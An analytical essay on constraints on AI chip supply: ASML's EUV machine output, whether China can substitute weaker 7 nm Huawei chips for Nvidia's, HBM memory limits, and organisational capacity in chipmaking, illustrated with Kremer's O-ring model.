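### Why money does not quickly buy more machines

Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion by Patel's estimate, against $50 billion for the gigawatt that depends on them. That may be too high, because he assumes more than $340 million per machine, which is closer to the price he expects in 2028. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix recently ordered about 30 for $7.9 billion, or some $260 million each. Because a machine works for about a decade, its cost per gigawatt is a small fraction of 1% of the total. A company building data centres could therefore pay twice as much for lithography with little effect on its total costs.

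A higher price would change who gets the machines, but it would not soon increase the number available. ASML has not raised prices very much. Patel says it has never raised them by more than it improved the machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that strong demand gave the company more freedom on pricing, though customers order so far ahead that any change would take time to show. The price of an EUV machine in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its shadow price.

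ASML's output is hard to expand partly because so many companies are involved. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Patel says that more than ten thousand businesses contribute, counting the suppliers of suppliers. ASML cannot ship a machine with 95% of its parts, so it can raise output by half only if nearly all of these businesses expand or have spare capacity. In July, for example, Dassen said that ASML would be practically finished with the 3600D by the end of 2026 because it would run out of the Zeiss optics made for that model. A customer who wanted another 3600D in 2027 could not buy one at any price, although ASML would sell them a newer model.

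Skilled labour is also scarce. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics. He also estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors, which would mean fewer than 1,200 mirrors a year at ASML's 2026 output. That is too few for a mass-production line, and Patel calls the work quite artisanal. New staff need long training before they can make parts to the required accuracy. ASML's engineers build and test each machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer and put it back together, which takes many months. Intel says that assembling a High-NA machine on site takes six months and 250 engineers.

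Patel's last reason is that many suppliers do not believe the demand forecasts. Labs say how much compute they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and the companies further up the chain plan for even less, in some cases half. These reductions compound, so if Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each prepared for 20% less than their customer asked for, Zeiss would prepare for only 41% of what the labs wanted.

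Patel attributes the suppliers' slow expansion to a failure to grasp how important AI will be. Another explanation, less flattering to the labs, is that suppliers would bear much of the loss if the forecasts were wrong. Many chip booms have ended badly, and a mirror maker that triples its workforce for a two-year boom has nowhere else to sell the mirrors. Even a supplier that believes the forecasts might therefore prefer to expand slowly. Customers can take on some of that risk by paying deposits or signing long contracts. Doubt about the forecasts is probably the cause of slow expansion that can change fastest.

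### What ASML's expansion does to the ceiling

ASML shipped only 48 EUV machines in 2025, but the supply outlook changed in 2026. The company planned to expand from about 65 mainstream machines a year to about 85 in 2027, and in July it said it was studying 110 for 2028. If it reaches that number, it will exceed the output Patel expected for 2030 two years early. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the expansion would fit into its existing factory space, so the limit on machine numbers was less rigid than Patel had suggested in March.

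ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom, according to van Gerven (2026) in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. It then built up capacity that it could switch on when needed. In April 2026 Fouquet promised that ASML would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reported less concern after the July announcement.

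Relief lasted three months, until ASML warned in October that it expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that customers had raised their forecasts again, mainly because they expected more investment in AI, and that some were asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had not cut its own plans. According to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), it was looking for ways to exceed the 30% capacity increase it had been studying for 2028, and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8.

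The new machines will also be faster. ASML plans 30% more machines for 2027 than for 2026, and Dassen said they would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines did, because the mix was shifting towards newer models. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and its sales of service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

These plans raise Patel's ceiling for 2030 considerably. If ASML reaches 110 machines in 2028 and stays there, the fleet will grow to about 755 instead of 700. At an average of 100 wafers an hour, that fleet could supply about 300 gigawatts a year. Most of the increase comes from speed, since the extra machines add only about 8%.

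The next table shows when lithography would become the limit if new AI capacity doubled every year from 20 gigawatts in 2026 and AI could get half of all EUV time. It keeps Patel's figure of three and a half machines per gigawatt but uses ASML's production plans, with output held at 110 machines a year after 2028.

| Year | EUV machines at year end | Most that half of them could supply (GW) | New AI capacity wanted (GW) |
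|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 49 | 20 |
| 2027 | 425 | 61 | 40 |
| 2028 | 535 | 76 | 80 |
| 2029 | 645 | 92 | 160 |
| 2030 | 755 | 108 | 320 |

Demand passes supply in 2028, the year Patel gave. Using his own lower figures for ASML's output reduces supply in 2028 from 76 gigawatts to 74, which makes no real difference. Even machines twice as fast would delay the shortage by only a little over a year, because demand doubles annually and soon uses up any one-time gain. For the same reason, large errors in Patel's inputs change his date only modestly.

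The date depends mainly on how fast demand grows. If new capacity grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, it reaches only about 100 gigawatts in 2030, just under what half of the machines could supply. If AI slumps or investors lose patience, that would therefore be more certain to undo the forecast than any extra machines ASML is likely to build. Other sources of supply could also push the date back, such as 7 nm chips, which fabs can print without EUV, or Chinese EUV machines, though Patel does not expect China to make many by 2030.

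ASML could in principle keep expanding by 30% a year, which would bring the fleet to about 865 machines by the end of 2030. Half of them could supply about 124 gigawatts at Patel's rate, far below demand that doubles every year. After the July announcement, analysts expected slower growth than this. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* called the 2028 expansion very likely but forecast that sales growth would fall below 10% a year in 2029 and 2030, with little new capacity.

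ASML's October warning is good evidence that fabs want more machines than they can get, and it came earlier than Patel predicted. It is weaker evidence that lithography limits the output of AI chips. A chipmaker that fears being last in the queue has good reason to order early and ask for more than it needs, and ASML has good reason to tell investors that demand is strong. The fabs may also lack finished buildings or other equipment, in which case they could not yet use an extra EUV machine. Van Gerven points out that chipmakers themselves have been cautious about expanding, and that ASML could become the limit if new fabs go ahead on the scale that Musk has proposed. Patel will be right about 2028 only if chipmakers finish their new fabs and then have to wait for lithography machines.

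## The case that chips can be substituted, and its limits

SMIC makes 7 nm chips on DUV machines by multipatterning. If enough of those chips can do the work of a smaller number of better ones, China could develop frontier AI without EUV. The global shortage that Dylan Patel expects by 2028 or 2029 would also matter less, because chipmakers elsewhere could use their old 7 nm fabs. Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that China could make this substitution, while debating with Dwarkesh Patel whether Nvidia should sell chips there.

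### Huang's argument

Huang argues that a large number of slow chips can do as much computation as a few fast ones because AI work runs in parallel. A lab splits a training run across thousands of chips, which calculate at the same time and exchange results. The slow chips use more electricity, but Huang says performance per watt matters only where power is scarce, as it is in the United States. He says China has so much energy that some of its data centres stand empty with the power already connected.

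He also thinks 7 nm chips are good enough in themselves. He calls them essentially Hopper, the generation on which labs trained most of the models in use when he spoke. That overstates them a little, since Nvidia's own 7 nm chip was the A100, the generation before Hopper.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that China has only older HBM, which might supply data almost ten times more slowly than the newest kind. Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company and can link enough chips to make up for each chip's slower memory.

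His other argument is that better algorithms help more than a newer node does. He estimates that better transistors bring a gain of about 25% a year, while good computer science can bring a tenfold gain. As an example, he claims a fiftyfold gain for Blackwell over Hopper, although the transistors improved by only about 75%. If most progress comes from design and software, China's researchers matter more to it than the newer node it lacks.

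Nvidia has a lot to gain from this argument. Tom's Hardware quotes Huang saying that the company's sales in China have "dropped to zero", and if China already has all the chips it needs, export controls shut Nvidia out of a market without slowing China. That is a good reason to check his figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Other people have estimated most of the quantities he relies on.

### What it takes to replace a better chip

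The time for one step of a training run is roughly

T = W / (N × s) + E

where W is the amount of calculation, N the number of chips, s the speed of each and E the time they spend exchanging data. Halving the speed and doubling the number leaves the first term unchanged, which is Huang's point. The second term usually grows, because more of the data has to travel between chips instead of within them.

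Suppose a step takes ten seconds, eight for calculation and two for exchanging data between chips. With twice as many chips, each half as fast, the calculation still takes eight seconds. If the exchange now takes four, the step takes twelve. Getting back to ten would mean cutting the calculation to six seconds, which requires a third more chips, or about 2.7 times the original number, even if the extra chips caused no further delay.

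The distances matter because links get much slower as they get longer. Dylan Patel estimates that data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that.

Weaker chips also take more silicon. Most large AI chips join two dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. One defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working, according to an example in a 2026 study of Huawei by the research group Epoch AI. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, and about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor, the Ascend 950.

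Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason. On these figures, it gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip contains less silicon, so a data centre needs more chips.

Engineering time is harder to estimate. Huawei's software for programming its chips, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Even when software works, its quality can matter as much as the hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which one program for serving models got almost five times as much output as another from the same Nvidia rack. Chinese engineers could close much of the software gap with practice, so this disadvantage will probably shrink the fastest.

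### Huawei's clusters and Nvidia's racks

Huawei already sells a system built on Huang's principle. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with optical cables between racks. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack with copper. The table compares the two systems, using the B300 as the Blackwell chip. I calculated the totals by multiplying Epoch AI's figures for one chip by the number of chips. The operations figure for the 910C comes from Epoch AI's production estimates, and the 16-bit operations figure for Blackwell is approximate.

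| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | about 300 | about 145–180 |
| 4-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | not supported | 972 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link speed per chip (terabytes per second) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Power for the chips alone (kilowatts) | about 270 | about 100 |

The power figures are based on assumed draws of 700 watts for a 910C, the rated maximum for Nvidia's H200, and 1,400 watts for a B300, its own rating. They exclude switches, optical links and cooling, and Huawei's system needs more of all three.

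The table's memory figures support Huang. Each chip reads from its own memory, so spreading a model over five times as many chips leaves each one with less to read. Huawei's system can read data from memory about twice as fast as Nvidia's, although each of its chips is much slower. Huawei's system also does 16-bit arithmetic faster.

The comparison depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and many models work well with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Newer Nvidia chips are designed for these formats, while the 910C lacks native support for the 8-bit format that Nvidia uses. For a model that can run at 4 bits, Nvidia's single rack does over three times as much work as Huawei's sixteen racks would at 16 bits.

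Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is far larger, connecting up to 8,192 chips. It is planned for the last quarter of 2026. If fully equipped with Ascend 950DTs, the version with faster memory, it would match about 17 Nvidia racks on 4-bit operations and 57 on memory bandwidth.

Those totals assume that the chips can keep one another supplied with data. In an NVL72, any chip can send data to any other at full speed, and the CloudMatrix can do the same at its lower speed. The SuperPoD is too big for that. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system, so chips at opposite ends share links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published how much data can cross the network at once.

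This design is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks, or experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are very short, so slow links do less harm. Epoch AI thinks good engineering could narrow Huawei's disadvantage in real use, but it does not think the evidence shows that engineering eliminates the disadvantage.

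### Matching 100,000 H200s

Dwarkesh Patel put the 910C at between a third and a half of an H200, a Hopper chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory. Epoch AI's production totals imply almost 80% for 16-bit arithmetic, so his range looks too low there. His range is about right for an 8-bit model, because the H200 runs 8-bit models at twice its 16-bit speed. If the 910C had to run the same model at 16 bits, it would reach about 39% of the H200's speed.

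Replacing 100,000 H200s takes 200,000 to 300,000 Chinese chips with a third to a half of the H200's performance. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, and each 910C needs two, but the share of dies that work is uncertain. *China AI Chips*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, gives a reported yield of 20 to 40% for SMIC's 7 nm process and more than 80% as the yield competitive production usually needs. ChoZan is a weak source for such an important number, although the 18% yield implied by Epoch AI's example is close to the bottom of the reported range.

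| | 100,000 H200s | 200,000 chips at half the performance | 300,000 chips at a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers at 40% yield | – | 12,500 | 18,750 |
| Logic wafers at 20% yield | – | 25,000 | 37,500 |
| Logic wafers at 80% yield | about 2,000 | – | – |
| Stacks of HBM | 600,000 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
| Power for the chips (megawatts) | 70 | 140 | 210 |
| Power for the whole site (megawatts) | 140 | 280 | 420 |

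The table again assumes 700 watts a chip and doubles the chips' power to cover servers, networking and cooling. It leaves out chips lost in packaging and any extra chips needed because of slower communication, so substitution would take somewhat more chips than the table shows.

China can supply the electricity. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that China had many multi-gigawatt substations at aluminium mills, which it could convert to serve data centres in under six months. An extra 140 to 280 megawatts would be a small part of one such site's capacity.

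There are enough wafers too, although the job takes at least six times as many as it would with H200s. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At the 2026 rate, even the worst case in the table takes less than three weeks of output. But the chips would arrive slowly. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer to a finished chip, compared with about three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

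The supply of memory limits how far weaker chips can replace advanced ones. In the same report, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million stacks of HBM in 2026. A cluster of weaker chips equal to 100,000 H200s would use most or all of them, because it needs roughly three to four times as many stacks as a cluster of H200s. Substituting weaker chips therefore makes the memory shortage worse.

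### How many chips China can make

When Dwarkesh Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said millions. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and estimated 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are 800,000 chips for Huawei and 4.5 million for Nvidia. Counting the two dies in each 910C separately would raise Huawei's 2025 total to only about 1.5 million.

Much of that output depended on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and that China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing restrictions and enforcing them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

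Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which agrees with Huawei's own expectation, as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. Epoch AI worked out what memory was available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
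| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them partly from unusual jumps in two distributors' sales, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The 950PR shows how far Huawei can substitute for HBM and what it gives up by doing so. A model first reads the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer, which takes a lot of reading from memory. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage, where slower memory matters less, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT. In 2025, SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. It was about right on how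 many chips Chinese HBM could support, but it underestimated how far Huawei would redesign its chips around the shortage.

Epoch AI converts all of these chips into H100-equivalents by their arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's expected 5.9 million to 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. Cambricon, another Chinese supplier, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs HBM. If it met that target with chips as fast as the average Ascend, the two companies together would produce about 5% as much compute as Nvidia. Adding Google's and Amazon's chips to the American side would lower that percentage.

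Huang claimed that China has more chipmaking capacity than it needs. His claim has merit for 7 nm wafers in 2026. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity to make the 910C for a year, it would produce roughly 6 to 12 million chips before packaging losses, at a yield of 20 to 40%. That is at least four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in total. So some of SMIC's capacity for AI chips goes unused for lack of memory, like the spare processors in the earlier example of fixed proportions.

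Even with unlimited memory, China would not reach parity. By Epoch AI's measure, those 6 to 12 million chips equal 20 to 40% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and making them would leave SMIC with no advanced wafers for phones or other companies' AI chips.

China's requests also point to memory. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, and SemiAnalysis noticed that it did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Beijing may have left those out because Washington was sure to refuse, but the request fits the production figures. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that a year later, in September, Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand, although it had brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia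 AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the chip would still trail Nvidia's best.

Huang's critics disputed his claim about volume more than his claim about parallel work. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* called Chinese fab capacity his biggest exaggeration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called the claim false and asked why powered data centres would sit empty in a country with plenty of chips. A chip shortage would leave them empty. If Huang is right that they are empty, every extra chip would add compute in China, while more power would add almost none. Dwarkesh Patel made the same point in the interview, and added that the heads of Chinese labs say they are short of compute.

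Mowshowitz, who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, also thinks Huang contradicts himself. Huang said China has plenty of compute, but also that the United States has a hundred times as much as anywhere else. Both could be true if "plenty" means enough for a particular purpose, which seems to be what Huang has in mind.

### Old fabs outside China

Dwarkesh Patel proposed to Dylan Patel in March that the same idea might relieve a world shortage of EUV machines. The A100, made at 7 nm, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the first Blackwell chips do a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could use in a new 7 nm chip. Dwarkesh suggested that if the world has about as much capacity at 7 nm as at 3 nm, old fabs could supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

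Dylan Patel replied that the comparison understates the old chip's disadvantage. Nvidia built the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, while its later chips devote more of their silicon to shorter number formats. Communication widens the gap further, because dividing a model over more and smaller chips sends more of its traffic over slow links. DeepSeek used 160 chips to serve one of its models. Patel says that in tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, Blackwell had about 20 times Hopper's throughput at the same response speed, although a count of operations would imply a factor of two or three.

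That example also supports Huang's argument, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. The twentyfold gain came from design, networking and packaging, and some of it should carry over to a new 7 nm chip. Dylan Patel agrees, but says some of what Nvidia does at 3 nm is impossible at 7 nm. Better packaging doesn't close the gap either, because TSMC can also apply it to 3 nm chips. Huawei put two dies in the 910C, but Nvidia put two larger and better dies in Blackwell.

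If a new 7 nm chip did a tenth as much work per watt as Rubin, 100 gigawatts of them would do only as much work as ten gigawatts of Rubin. Each gigawatt would still need its own buildings, power and memory, and making the memory would still take EUV capacity. By Dylan Patel's figures, memory wafers account for about 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin. Making the processors on DUV machines would not eliminate those passes, and weaker chips would need more memory for the same amount of work.

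Huang has no plans to go back to 7 nm. He told Dwarkesh Patel that redesigning chips for an older node would take more research and development than anyone could afford, but that he would do it "in a heartbeat" if the world's capacity could never grow again. Old fabs are therefore a reserve for the late 2020s that chipmakers would use only in a severe shortage. Dylan Patel thinks a shortage that severe is possible but unlikely. Using the old fabs would somewhat raise his ceiling on the world's AI chips but would not remove it.

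### One cluster or a whole industry

A single Chinese lab can do what Huang describes. Matching 100,000 H200s would take 13 to 20% of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, or a larger share of the half that have HBM. A government that wanted one lab at the frontier could give it those chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this is the comparison that matters. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, many of them Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. Even so, it argues that China could gather enough in one place to match the largest American training runs.

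The method gets harder as those runs grow. Matching 500,000 H200s would take 1 to 1.5 million Chinese chips, more than all the HBM-equipped Ascends of 2026. CSIS expects that by 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips, and that China's patchwork of sources will no longer be enough. The lab also cannot use the chips in its training cluster to run experiments or serve customers.

On present evidence, China's total output of chips is too small to make up for their lower quality. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it called very aggressive assumptions, and still found that Huawei would fall short. Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's and there are fewer of them, so the two disadvantages multiply.

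Better algorithms do not change this comparison much. A method that cuts the compute needed for a model by a factor of ten helps an American lab as much as a Chinese one, once both know it. ChinaTalk adds that finding such methods takes compute. Such methods help China most if the goal is a fixed level of ability, because it could reach that level sooner with the chips it has. The underlying disagreement between Huang and Dwarkesh Patel is whether a fixed level is enough. Huang thinks China already has more than enough compute for the dangerous uses that worry his critics. Patel thinks there is no such threshold, because more compute always makes a better model and lets a country run more copies of it. His example was hacking, where a million copies of a capable model are much more dangerous than a thousand.

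Memory may not stay China's tightest limit for long. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute is nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects the gap in compute per gigabyte to widen to nine times because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Nvidia would then have about 100 times as much total compute and about 32 times as much total memory bandwidth.

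In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, but Huawei still produces only 12 to 18% of the compute that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Part of the growing gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips comes from the process node. Nvidia's Rubin uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production has 113 million. This roughly twofold difference is much smaller than the tenfold one that Huang rightly dismisses, and Huawei can offset some of it with larger packages. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, but not in Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so on a denser process. More HBM would therefore increase China's output the most in 2026 and 2027. By 2028, better chips would increase it nearly as much, and access to EUV machines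 would matter again for making them, unless Chinese firms can build the machines themselves.

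## The case for organisational capacity

China cannot buy an EUV machine at any price, but the organisational argument starts earlier, with the fact that ASML and its suppliers had to learn to make one.

The case for organisational capacity is that the ability to organise is scarcer than any machine. Skilled people change employers and countries, and money is plentiful, yet very few organisations turn people and money into production at the frontier. TSMC dominates contract chipmaking, three companies supply Nvidia with HBM, and one sells EUV machines. On this view, each of these chokepoints results from a long effort to organise people, money and suppliers.

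Spending figures give some support to the case for organisational capacity. ASML's EUV research cost more than €6 billion over 17 years. TSMC spent $11.1 billion on capital investment in the first three months of 2026 alone, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and still had $106 billion in cash and marketable securities. Many companies and governments could have paid for the research, so its cost does not explain why only ASML succeeded.

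The last step of this argument is the weakest. EUV machines also took physicists and patient investors, so someone could equally call them a product of talent or of capital. And what once made a machine scarce may not be what a buyer lacks now. A bakery that is short of oven space needs another oven, even if the first one took skill to build. To show that organisation is the binding bottleneck, supporters of this view need evidence that more of it would raise output today, with the people, money and machines that already exist. Their case is most plausible over a decade or so, for a country or company entering a stage of production that is new to it, and has little bearing on a lab that needs to rent chips this year.

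### Four abilities

Organisational capacity is testable only if an observer can check for it before knowing whether a firm will succeed. Here it means four abilities.

A firm needs to coordinate many independent suppliers so that their parts fit together and arrive on time. Even TSMC finds this hard. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that the company was pulling in all the equipment it could and pressing suppliers to go faster, but that supply was still very tight.

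It also needs to learn by doing. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", according to the chip industry website SemiWiki. During the ramp, engineers find out why chips fail and correct the process, and most of that work cannot begin until the machines are running.

People at one layer of the industrial stack have to use what people at other layers know. TSMC gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because that node's production has to work closely with research. It also plans with the companies that design the chips, starting at least two to three years ahead, according to a copy of its January 2026 earnings call on SemiWiki.

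Finally, someone has to commit money before demand is certain. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, much of it on fabs that take about three years to build. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter* reported that Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real. The ability to take this risk is the hardest to separate from wealth, because a company with $106 billion in reserve can survive a mistake that would bankrupt a mirror maker.

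### How to measure them

The simplest measure is the time it takes to add capacity, and the table gives typical durations. The last two rows come from Wei, and the others from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Rent chips | almost none |
| Buy chips | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
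| Upgrade a fab significantly | about 2 years |
| Build a new fab | 2–3 years |
| Ramp up a new fab | 1–2 years |

Comparing an organisation's speed with that of others doing the same job with similar equipment gives a useful measure of how well it is organised. A long build time does not by itself indicate poor organisation, since fabs are harder to build than data centres.

For chips, the measure could be the time from ordering the machines to reaching volume production. TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows why the start and end points matter. The building was complete by April 2026, but TSMC expected volume production only in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later. Some of that time is spent installing and tuning machines, which a better organisation might do faster, but some may be spent waiting for the machines to arrive. Companies also set their own definitions of "volume production",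 so a fair comparison would use a fixed target, such as 20,000 wafers a month at a given yield.

Yield measures learning more directly, but it also depends on chip size, so researchers should compare how quickly defects per square centimetre fall. Companies rarely publish these figures. TSMC said only that its 2 nm process had entered volume production with "good yield". Profit margins are a rough substitute, because they also depend on prices and on how fast a company writes off its equipment. An analyst said TSMC's 3 nm process had begun ramping up in late 2022, and TSMC expected it to reach the company's average margin only in the second half of 2026.

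Data centres are easier to observe from outside. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to date when land clearing starts, when a site begins operating and when it reaches a gigawatt of capacity. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt, counting projected dates. Colossus 2 was among the fastest, and xAI expected to build it in 12 months.

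This range is imperfect evidence of differences in organisation, because the method hides some of them. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. In those cases, every company is given the same time to fit out the building, a stage at which a good organiser might gain months. The measured time also excludes any wait for permits or a grid connection before land clearing begins, so a company that waited three years for power and then built in one year would look very quick.

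### The O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, offers a reason why small differences in how well people do each job can produce large differences in output. He modelled production as a series of tasks in which a single mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His formula is

y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

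Here y is expected output and n is the number of tasks, each done by one worker. The quality of a task, q, is the average share of the product's value that remains after the task is done. B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes, k is the amount of capital, and α determines how much extra capital raises output.

The part in brackets matters most, because the losses multiply:

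| Quality of every step | Value left after 10 steps | Value left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 90% | 35% | almost nothing |

A firm cannot fix a badly done step by putting more people on it. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. But a firm can repeat the whole process and throw away the failures, as SMIC does when it starts extra wafers to make up for its low yield. This is affordable only while wafers are fairly cheap and plentiful.

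The model also suggests why talent and capital, though mobile, move mostly to firms that already work well. If a firm improves one of ten steps from 90% to 99%, the value of its product rises by about 8 percentage points when the other nine steps are at 99%, but by only 3.5 when they are at 90%. The better firm will therefore pay more for a skilled worker. It will also use more capital, because its workers waste less of it.

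Kremer applies this to a puzzle from early twentieth-century cotton mills. A worker in New England did the work of 1.5 British workers or nearly six Indian or Chinese ones, on the same equipment. In a process with 100 steps, being 1.8% worse at each step produces a sixfold gap. Small differences could therefore explain the gap between workers, but nobody had measured the quality of each step to confirm it.

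Under the formula, raising the quality of any one step by 1% raises output by 1%, so no step is the bottleneck in the way that memory was in the earlier example of processors and memory. Raising the quality of all ten steps by 1% would raise output by about 10.5%. If good organisation does that, it is worth far more than a 1% improvement in lithography or packaging alone.

But quality in Kremer's model belongs to individual workers, and in the basic version firms find the right ones without effort. A company with poor quality then only needs to pay for better people, which would make talent the scarce input. The model supports the case for organisation only if the quality of a person's work also depends on colleagues, routines and suppliers. Kremer partly allows for this in a later version, where employers cannot see skill perfectly, so they match people badly and workers invest too little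 in their own skills.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* extends the idea from tasks to whole industries. When inputs are complements, a problem at any point in a supply chain can cut output substantially. Firms spend about half of their revenue on goods from other firms, so losses pass repeatedly from supplier to customer. In the simplest case, the total loss is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times the original loss, or about double.

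### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Writers on tacit knowledge argue that much of organisational capacity cannot be written down, which would prevent a newcomer from buying it as a set of instructions. Tacit knowledge is what people can do but cannot fully explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying that "we know more than we can tell". The Moscow Times' *Unraveling the Cryptic Nature of Know-How* (2014) gives the example of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, who could not make others better at returning a serve by describing how he does it.

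Dan Wang applied the idea to chips in his 2018 essay *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*. He divides technology into tools, instructions and process knowledge. A novice with a fine kitchen and a detailed recipe will probably still cook a poor meal, because they lack process knowledge. In a fab, process knowledge includes how to store wafers and how much current to use at each stage. Wang thinks it matters more than the tools or the patents, and that it disappears when factories close. He cites the Ise shrine in Japan, which its caretakers have torn down and rebuilt every 20 years for 1,200 years, partly so that each generation learns how to build it.

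Part of Wang's argument is out of date. He wrote that any firm with enough capital could buy the tools, and in 2018 it was reasonable to conclude that know-how separated TSMC from a rich newcomer. Chinese firms can no longer buy EUV machines, and customers elsewhere have to wait for them, so a rich newcomer in 2026 may lack the tools as well as the know-how.

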